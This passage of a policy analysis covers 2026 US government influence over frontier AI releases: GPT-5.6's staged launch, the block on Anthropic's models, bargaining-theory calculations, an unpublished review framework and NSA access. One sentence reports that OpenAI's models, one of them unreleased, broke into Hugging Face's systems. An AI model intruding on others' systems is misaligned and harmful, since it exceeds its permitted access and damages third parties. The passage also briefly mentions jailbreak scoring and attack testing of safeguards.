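When OpenAI's limited launch began on 26 June, Altman called it "bad news" and said it had replaced a planned open launch, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. About 20 customers got the model at first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback on them. The company objected publicly to making this the long-term default and said it was working with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models.

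CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had given the company a "green light", Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI announced the broad launch late that night and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

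### Who decided the timing

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, citing the disclaimer in the June order. By this account, companies alone choose when to launch a model and who gets it.

This accurately described the law, and nobody has produced an order that told OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic had also decided its own timing in June. Officials asked it to pause, it declined, and the Commerce Department shut it out of every foreign market within three days of its launch. Anthropic also cut off Americans, because the way the order was written left it no practical way to keep serving them, though the White House could reply that the department had controlled only exports and that the company made that choice itself.

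Other officials had described the policy differently. By 14 June, according to Nolan, an administration official had told Axios that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. Lutnick reportedly wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June order.

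OpenAI also had no published standard it could meet in order to launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited launch that a licensing regime already existed in practice, but that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements.

The GPT-5.6 episode is best described as an implied threat. No one is known to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused, but it had just watched a rival lose two products after refusing, and an official had said that the next model of that kind would need to go through the government. Kessler's remark is the strongest evidence that officials saw the Anthropic order as a warning to others, but he made it after GPT-5.6 was released, so it can't show what OpenAI believed in June. OpenAI had begun cooperating before the order and might well have accepted some testing and a phased launch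 anyway. The pressure more likely reduced the number of customers who could have the model and increased the government's say in choosing them.

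## Why companies accept access requests they may refuse

No known order required OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the June order lets developers decline to give early access. A company can still have good reasons to accept a request it could lawfully refuse. Bargaining theory helps sort those reasons because it starts from what each side would get without a deal.

### Bargaining with and without a threat

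Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how to share the gain. He measured each person's gain relative to the outcome without cooperation. He assumed, among other things, that the two bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, and proved that they would choose the deal with the largest product of their gains. If they can pay each other in money, both make the same profit.

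Suppose a government gains 10 units of value from early access to a model, and the developer loses 4 by granting it. A deal creates a net gain of 6, so each side should get 3, and the government should give the developer 7 in return.

This theory assumes that neither side can help or harm the other without the other's consent, which isn't true of a government that can block a product. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) handles such cases by letting each side commit itself to a threat. The zero point is then replaced by the outcome if both threats were carried out. Suppose the government threatens a block that would cost the developer 16 and the government 2. A deal now avoids that combined loss of 18 and also creates the gain of 6, which makes 24 in all, or 12 each. This brings the developer from −16 to −4, which is what giving access costs it, so the government pays nothing instead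 of 7, without having blocked anything.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) added time to the bargaining problem and found that the player who loses more from waiting concedes more. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each refusal delays agreement. If each player loses a fixed amount per round and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets the whole pie. In another version, the pie keeps a fraction *d*₁ of its value each round for the first proposer and *d*₂ for the other player, and the first proposer gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). That share is 71% if *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.8, and 36% if the two values are swapped.

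In Rubinstein's theory the players agree at once because both can work out how the talks would end. Anthropic and the Commerce Department took 18 days, so at least one of them probably misjudged the other or needed the time for something else, such as testing the new filter. The theory is also limited in what it can predict here. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that several outcomes can be stable when the players can affect each other's payoffs while they disagree.

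### What each side can lose

A developer can lose sales and market position. Axios reported that when Fable 5 went offline, automated work stopped halfway through and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described the market as "constant leapfrogging". In such a market, a few weeks matter a great deal. The developer with the best model also has the most to lose. The economist Rasmusen makes the general point that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

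Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June the block led the forecasting company FutureSearch to cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice.

The state can lose in three ways. A dangerous model may reach criminals or foreign governments. The state's agencies may lose a tool they want, as some NSA analysts did when Anthropic shut down Mythos 5. Blocking a popular American product can also hurt the state politically. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", and an 18-day block helps with only one of those aims. David Sacks said publicly that restricting American models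 departed from Trump's strategy, and the investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish".

The Pentagon could wait longer than most agencies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic, however, could get permission to export from the United States only from the US government.

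### A worked example from June

The calculation here is only an illustration. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what risks its executives had in mind, or whether they put numbers on them.

Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days. OpenAI's limited launch lasted about 12 days, from 26 June until news of the government's go-ahead on 8 July. Let *p* be the chance that a company that refuses a request will face a block as long as Anthropic's. Refusing then costs 18*p* days on average, while complying costs 12 days for certain. If the company cares only about delay, it should comply when *p* is above 12/18, or about 0.67. (Counting to the public release on 9 July makes it 13 days and raises the threshold to 0.72.)

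If the company had to wait the full 30 days that the June order allows, *p* would have to be above 30/18, or 1.67, for avoiding delay to justify complying. No probability can be that high, so the company would need some other reason to comply. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Cost of complying, in days | Cost of a block, in days | Comply if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
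| The June dates | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |
| The full 30-day window | 30 | 18 | Never |
| The full window, but the company would have spent 20 of those days testing anyway | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |
| The full window, and each blocked day does twice the damage of a day's delay | 30 | 36 | 0.83 |
| The full window, and a block of 60 days | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |

Counting a blocked day as twice as damaging as a day of limited launch is reasonable. A block takes the product away from customers who have already built their work around it, while a limited launch leaves some customers with access.

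Complying doesn't remove the risk of a block. American officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the Commerce Department still blocked the model. The choice therefore depends on how much complying lowers the risk. If a company that complies still has a 10% chance of a block, the threshold on the June dates rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

Complying can also affect more than the release date. Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. He had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. A company that lets officials comment on its customer list gives up some control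 over who can use its model, which the table doesn't show.

### Reasons beyond the delay

A company therefore needs some further benefit to accept a 30-day wait, and it may have wanted part of the delay for itself. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. It planned further attacks by human experts during the limited launch, and wanted to see whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. OpenAI would have done some of this testing anyway, though perhaps with the product already on sale, since Altman said the limited launch had replaced an open one.

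*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper, gives another reason a developer might choose a phased release without being pressured. In its calculations, defenders are safer when their AI is better than the attackers', and gain little when both sides get the same model on the same day. Giving defenders the model first therefore reduces attacks in these calculations, and remains the developer's best choice across the range of uncertainty the paper considers. The estimates of what the AI models can do came from a panel of language models, so the numbers should be treated with some caution. The argument also supports early access for anyone who protects computers, such as hospitals and banks, but it gives no reason to put an intelligence agency ahead of them.

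A company may also fear worse than 18 days. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The prospectus also listed lost revenue, disruption and reputational damage as possible effects of government actions (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Companies have to disclose risks in a prospectus and tend to list many, but Anthropic had already experienced most of these when it wrote the warning, three months after the controls ended.

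Finally, companies can gain contracts and trusted-partner status by taking part, and Levi and colleagues expect that they may also be first to get federal cybersecurity resources. RUSI suggests that being named a trusted partner may be worth more commercially than staying out. A developer that expects a large contract could rationally accept a 30-day wait even if it saw no chance that the government would block its release.

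### One company's punishment as a warning to others

The calculation treats *p* as known, but a company must estimate it from very few cases. Laplace's rule estimates it as the number of punishments plus one, divided by the number of refusals plus two. Before any company has refused, this gives 1/2. After one refusal and one punishment it gives 2/3, which equals the threshold on the June dates. A single block could therefore change the next company's decision.

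Blocking a release can benefit a government overall even if it does the government more harm than good in that case, because later companies may comply without being blocked. The Information described a "new normal" for AI companies after the dispute with Anthropic, and reported that Altman told staff the limited launch was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. This reporting fits the theory, but the earlier evidence that OpenAI was already working with officials before the block fits it less well.

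Anthropic's case was also a poor guide to what OpenAI could expect. After a report of a specific flaw, Anthropic had declined to withdraw a model already on sale, whereas OpenAI was asked to limit a model before launch. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in public for months, so executives elsewhere could reasonably have thought that a quieter company would be treated more gently. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because of what GPT-5.6 could do, not as part of a stricter approach.

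### Competing to agree first

A refusal is riskier when rivals comply. If two leading developers both refused, officials would have to block two popular products at once or accept the refusals. Suppose *p* is 0.4 if both refuse but 0.8 if only one does. A company that complies expects to lose 12 days whatever its rival does. A company that refuses expects to lose 7 days if its rival also refuses but 14 if its rival complies, so each does best by matching the other. Both would lose less time by refusing together than by complying together, but neither can risk refusing without some assurance that the other will too.

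OpenAI's classified contract, announced within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, is the best example of a rival stepping in. The testing agreements of May 2026 are weaker evidence of competition. According to Digital Policy Alert, three companies signed on the same day, which looks more like parallel talks with one agency than a race. Anthropic and OpenAI had held testing agreements since 2024, so the three may have just been catching up.

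A company also loses fewer customers to a delay if its competitors have to wait too. For the first five days of OpenAI's limited launch, the public couldn't use Fable 5 either. Anthropic seems to apply similar reasoning to other safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but thinks the whole industry must carry out most of its plan for slowing frontier AI development together.

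### When officials come back for more

Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, predicted before the June order that a checkpoint for new models would let officials demand more and more. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026), he pointed to China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement and became a licence. He argued that an American official might start by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

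Repeated requests change the calculation only if one refusal affects later requests. A company that releases four major models a year and waits 12 days for each loses 48 days a year. If a single refusal would end the requests for good, the company would lose less time by refusing, even if an 18-day block were certain to follow. If officials would simply ask again, with the same risk of a block each time, the threshold stays at 0.67. A company that always complies never finds out how officials would respond to a refusal.

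Official demands grew in 2026. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a general commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. His letter four days later also named commitments to deal with security risks and report malicious activity. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But all six signed the same terms, so officials weren't pressing the companies one at a time, and audits and internal controls are very different from the political demands that Loesel feared. The courts' limits on permit conditions would help little against gradual demands like these, because a company that volunteers a concession has no condition to challenge.

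Repeated dealings also restrain officials, who need the developer's engineers and computing power for the next test. A company that feels cheated can go back to offering the minimum.

### Open-weight rivals

A threat to block a model is less convincing if people can download one that does the same things. Kimi K2.7 and other models matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the June flaw. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that a gap remained. Under either estimate, a long block protects the public less each month, while the political damage keeps growing.

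But the same rivals also hurt the developer, because its customers can switch to them while they wait. In Rubinstein's terms, both sides become less patient, and we can't tell from the theory who gains unless we know whose losses from delay grow faster. In June there were signs of pressure on both sides. Customers moved to Chinese models, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* noted that several outlets attributed the government's change of mind partly to worries about foreign competition. No official has confirmed that explanation, and the same article described Lutnick's conditions as "the price of getting back online". If that explanation is right, competition shortened the block, but the developer still had to meet conditions for release.

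### Whether published standards would help

RUSI argues that companies are weak because each one negotiates alone. With a shared, published standard, a developer could answer an unusual request by pointing to terms that everyone else had accepted. RUSI doesn't expect this to remove the pressure, only to make it easier to resist. In the two-company example above, a standard would give each developer a reason to believe the other would also refuse anything beyond the agreed terms. It would also cap the burden of complying, which a company can't otherwise know in advance.

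Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pressed the administration for a set procedure instead of case-by-case decisions, and by early July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the industry, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the flaw behind the June block would score low on the first measure, since older models could do the same things. That conclusion favors Anthropic, but an agreed scale would still have given both sides something more definite to argue about than whether the flaw was serious.

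The standard has to be public to work this way, because a developer can't appeal to terms it has never seen. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials presented a voluntary framework to selected companies in August and had no plans to publish it. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended.

The main objection to published standards is that fixed rules lag behind new risks. A standard written in 2025 might have focused on biological weapons and missed how quickly models would learn to find software flaws. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos told Axios that developers might also "game" the benchmarks in such rules. Officials need to be able to act on a new danger they see the day before a launch, whatever the standard says.

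RUSI proposes working in stages. Governments and companies would first agree on a common vocabulary for access and publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do, leaving formal standards for later. This addresses slowness but not gaming. A better answer to both is to keep the procedure fixed and let the tests change. Officials could keep the test questions secret and replace them at will, while published rules would set a maximum wait, require officials to give the developer reasons, limit what agencies could do with the model, and provide an appeal. A new danger might justify a new test at short notice, but it is much harder to see why it would justify an indefinite wait or a customer list that officials can change without explanation.

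## Government selection of early users and the unpublished framework, July to October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a set procedure to replace case-by-case decisions. By August the White House had written one, but it declined to publish it. Officials also seem to have had a bigger role that summer in deciding who could use new models first, although there is less evidence for this.

### Gold Eagle

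On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had called for in the June order. When many organisations run similar AI models over the same code, they waste effort on the same bugs, and its maintainers get more reports than they can handle. Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports from government and industry, check them, rank them by urgency and send repair information to defenders. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that this work had already begun.

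The clearinghouse has six members, according to the law firm Steptoe: the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the national cyber director, and the heads of CISA and the NSA. They can coordinate repairs but can't order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't explained which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection is important because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for theft, as the NSA's collection was before WannaCry.

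It was also unclear who could use the service. Another law firm's client note, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, said the service wasn't open to the public and might be limited to government and critical infrastructure.

### Who chooses the early users

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. Its story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly chosen early users themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. CNBC's two most specific claims each came from one person. The first was that Gold Eagle would have the White House approve which companies got new models, and the second was that the government would have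 to explicitly approve partners before future launches to them.

A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". "Scope" would cover a list of partners, so the statement directly contradicted the claim.

Some later accounts made the report sound more definite than it was. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* said that the partner lists "now require government approval", but CNBC's source was describing what would happen in the future. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle doesn't mention access to models.

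Still, officials had been intervening in such lists for months. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter on Mythos 5, and OpenAI submitted its customers' names for GPT-5.6. That record makes CNBC's report of a standing rule plausible, but nobody has produced a document containing one.

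Little is known about how officials choose early users. The June order sets two broad aims for the selection, secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure, but no criteria. The known groups of early users are the 100 or more American companies and agencies on Lutnick's list and the first customers for GPT-5.6, who number about 20. The White House has not published the names of the trusted partners under the June order or a way to become one. Companies still want the status, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

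There is a good argument for letting officials help choose early users. A developer has a commercial reason to favour its big customers, and CNBC noted that the companies' early users often included major enterprise clients. A rural hospital or a small water company may need the model more but have no sales relationship with the developer. CISA, which protects such organisations, got Mythos Preview well after the NSA did. A government list could correct this, but we can't tell whether the actual lists do so without seeing who is on them.

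### The August framework

On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House. Forlini reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended. Accounts differ on how many companies were there. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026), while the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported more than ten (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026).

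Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or were briefed afterwards. The table shows what they reported, mainly to Axios, and what their accounts leave out.

| Question | What participants have disclosed | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define either term, and the classified cyber threshold |
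| When does a developer submit a model? | As close to launch as possible, for up to 30 days | What happens if the tests take longer |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several offices | Which offices, and who has the final say |
| How do officials protect the model? | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it | Who reads the logs, and what follows from a breach |
| What may agencies do with it? | Nothing specific | Whether they may use it for anything except testing |
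| Who gets it next? | Trusted partners | Their names, the criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The storage and logging terms are the most encouraging part. Charnock and colleagues had recommended logging every operation. A complete log would show whether an agency had gone beyond testing, but it would help only if someone outside that agency could read it.

One leaked term is ambiguous. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a major change, since companies often use a new model internally for weeks before selling it. It could also mean government employees, because the June order told officials to write rules against insider risk. The second reading seems more natural for a term listed with logs and secure storage, but the accounts don't confirm either one.

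When officials ask for models close to launch, they can test roughly what the public will use, but the developer has the least time to change it. They also miss dangers that arise earlier. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the leaked terms don't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

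Yicai reported that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge of the work, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury Secretary and Lutnick led it together. If so, the Commerce Department has more influence in practice than the order gave it.

The framework isn't classified. The order makes the cyber benchmark secret but doesn't require secrecy for the rest, and observers had expected to see the framework. The White House official told Axios that documents may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would get the details. That left other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess what the framework contained.

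The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### Why open-weight models were left out

The framework covers only closed models, which run on the developer's own servers. It states that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release, according to Axios. Officials told companies at the August meeting that for now they wouldn't ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models.

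No official has publicly explained the decision. It is odd from a safety point of view. Lutnick could have Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Lobbying is one possible reason. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued through a coalition against early restrictions on open models, saying that such models increase competition and help defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the framework was presented. The timing suggests he may have lobbied them about it, but he has many other reasons to see both men.

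There are also practical reasons for leaving out open-weight models. The strongest ones come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which are very unlikely to give the American government an unreleased model. A programme that included open models would in practice apply only to American ones. Open-weight models were also some months behind in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's estimate, so officials may have thought that they would already have tested closed models with the same abilities. They would then know what open models would soon be able to do, but would have no way to delay their release.

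It isn't clear that the exemption helps open-weight developers. Nolan reported that some people thought it could benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory hurdles. Others argued that it could push customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval. Even companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

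### "We want access to all the models"

At an intelligence conference in Maryland in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said, "We want access to all the models," and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". Taken alone, these remarks sound like a demand for every unreleased model.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean an ordinary subscription, a copy running on government computers, or a model supplied for security tests. Kosiba was talking about models across the commercial market. He didn't name the companies in talks with the NSA or say whether any had given it an unreleased model, and his remarks don't show that the 30-day programme had started. He also said that NSA staff would check that the models' output complied with the law.

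Kosiba was talking about using the models as well as evaluating them. He said that better models were driving a more aggressive effort to obtain and deploy them. This is consistent with NSPM-11, the June security memorandum.

The New York Times had reported earlier that month, according to Defense One, that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is the best evidence so far that an agency has directed an early-access model at foreign targets, but it comes from unnamed officials. Evaluating a model's ability to find a weakness also isn't the same as exploiting one, though an agency that finds a real weakness in a Chinese network during an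 evaluation has no obvious reason to discard it. The NSA got this access through its own arrangements with Anthropic, not through the June order.

While the NSA's role grew, the civilian testers stopped publishing their results. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported on 10 June, a week after the order, that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Testing would continue, but the results would go only to other parts of the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that this was only a pause while agencies put the order into effect, but the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November.

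The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. If officials use those evaluations to judge a model, outsiders can now see neither the framework's rules nor the results. A company that disagrees with the government about how dangerous its model is, as Anthropic did in June, will have only its own tests to show the public.

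### Flaws found with early-access models

No public document settles whether an agency that uses an unreleased model to find a software flaw must submit the flaw to the equities process, in which officials decide whether to tell the software's maker. The process's charter predates such testing, and neither the announcement of Gold Eagle nor any leaked account of the framework mentions the process.

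An agency that preferred to keep such a flaw secret could cite the charter's exception for nondisclosure agreements, since the June order calls for nondisclosure terms when the government gets a model. This argument is weak because those terms exist to protect the developer's secrets, and telling Mozilla about a flaw in Firefox reveals nothing about how the model works. The argument would be stronger if the developer had found the flaw and reported it to the agency in confidence, because the agreement would then cover the flaw itself.

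The charter's deadlines are unlikely to be an obstacle, since they add up to only 13 business days. If a flaw is found on the first day of a 30-day review, nobody objects, and the decision follows at once, the maker could hear of it in less than three weeks, before any trusted partner has the model. Notifying the maker would take longer if the flaw were disputed.

Companies can send flaws for repair to Gold Eagle, whose members include the NSA's director, and no published rule stops the NSA from using a flaw before a patch is ready. China's reporting rule creates the same problem by law, whereas companies can decline to use Gold Eagle. Nobody has reported that the NSA has exploited a flaw sent to Gold Eagle, but a company worried about this will want a written limit on such use before it reports anything.

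A simple fix would be for developers' access agreements to require agencies to report any flaw in other companies' software to its maker by a fixed date. Without such a requirement, the best check is the classified report to Congress's intelligence committees, which includes the number of flaws agencies have excluded from the process. A sharp rise from 2026 onwards would suggest that agencies are reading the exception broadly, although only the committees would see that number.

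### Objections and replies

Critics on the left and right want the framework published. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

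One objection is that secrecy helps the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The developers that saw the draft know what officials will ask for and can plan their next model around it, while a new competitor has to guess. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered.

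The advantage is smaller than it first looks, because smaller companies aren't subject to the reviews either. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably not cover many developers with less advanced systems. The three companies that commented on the draft were the ones it would affect most. The advantage becomes serious when a smaller developer gets close to the frontier, or when customers and investors start to treat a government review as a mark of quality.

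Political favour is a more serious worry. The Center for American Progress imagined the White House secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It also suggested a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. Nobody has reported a case of either, and the Center consistently opposes this administration. But Judge Lin had already ruled that the government punished Anthropic for public criticism. Even if officials choose every partner on the merits, they can't prove it without disclosing how they chose.

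The third problem is that there is no appeal. A developer can't contest the NSA's decision about its model, and a bank that officials leave off a partner list may never learn why. Tech Policy Press contrasted this with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly argued that a hidden evaluation leaves outsiders unable to learn why officials reached a particular result.

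The strongest argument for keeping the framework secret is that publication would spoil the tests and help attackers. That justifies withholding the benchmark and detailed findings, but not how long a review may last, which agencies take part or what they may do with a model. The White House hasn't classified those terms. Tech Policy Press proposed a compromise based on export controls for hardware, where officials screen products using public measures such as processor speed. Under this proposal, officials could keep their attack tests classified but publish a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

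Another reply is that defenders need time, and somebody has to decide who goes first. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's phased approach in a statement quoted by TechTarget. She wanted critical infrastructure to have priority and companies to fix flaws before attackers could use them. This is a good reason to have a partner list. There may also be a reason not to publish all of it, because every organisation with an unreleased hacking model is a target for thieves. But Anthropic publicly named 12 of its first Glasswing partners, so naming some of them was evidently acceptable, and publishing the selection criteria would help thieves much less than publishing names.

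David Sacks's complaint was different and applies whether or not the rules are public. On 17 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat the best American models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote that other countries wouldn't follow American rules and that the United States could lose the race if "we bog ourselves down". A head start helps American defenders less when attackers can also use a comparable model.

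### Remedies before Congress

Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and its basis for blocking Anthropic's models. They also wanted Congress to write the rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a voluntary scheme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

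The developers want different laws. According to Yicai, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk models, despite what happened to the company in June. OpenAI wants a national standard that replaces state laws, and Google favors having an independent, federally supervised body check companies' voluntary audits.

The proposals in Congress overlap, and most would do one or more of three things.

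| Remedy | Where it appears | What it would change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act; AI Incident Reporting Act; Center for American Progress | Developers and Congress would know more about the rules or about serious incidents | A published rule can still be unfair |
| Judicial review | Center for American Progress | A judge could stop a restriction that has no legal basis | Informal requests, which leave no order to challenge |
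| Time-limited powers | Center for American Progress; the emergency shutdown bill is related | Officials could act quickly, but would have to justify a long block | Short delays that officials repeat for every model |

The disclosure bills differ in who gets the information. Tech Policy Press described the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as combining transparency requirements with independent audits and security tests. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. That would help Congress supervise the agencies, but it wouldn't tell a developer why officials have asked it to wait.

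Court review would probably have been too slow to matter in June unless Congress had set a deadline for it. Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's designation is a rough guide to the timing. A judge suspended one of the measures 17 days after the company sued, which is quick by ordinary standards, but the Commerce Department lifted its block on Fable 5 after 18 days. Court review would have helped more if the block had lasted months.

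Time limits have a similar weakness. The Center for American Progress doesn't propose a number of days. A 14-day limit would have ended the block on Fable 5 on 26 June, five days before the model returned. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing for Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6, whose limited launch lasted 13 days. A limit would help most at the partner stage, where the June order allows a wait of any length before public release.

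Another proposal, a bipartisan House bill called the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight into a federal framework under civilian leadership. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". That would separate the people who judge a model from those who want to use it for intelligence work. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's expertise on hacking, so the law would also have to limit what NSA staff could do with a model while advising the agency.

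The Center for American Progress also proposes letting Congress overrule a restriction, whatever law the president used to impose it. An override could be useful against a long, politically motivated block. But Congress would rarely act fast enough in a dispute that lasts two or three weeks, and a president could veto an override passed as an ordinary bill.

All of these remedies require someone to know that officials have made a request. OpenAI disclosed the request to limit GPT-5.6, but another developer might prefer to keep such a request quiet, and the government has no published duty to record it. A law could require officials to send a written request, with a reason and an end date, whenever they want a developer to delay a model or restrict its users. The developer could then use the document in court, and Congress could request it.

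## Allies placed behind US agencies, and cryptographic findings reported to the government, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head reportedly helped lead work on the unpublished August framework.

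### Why American agencies wanted to go first

A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that a US review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

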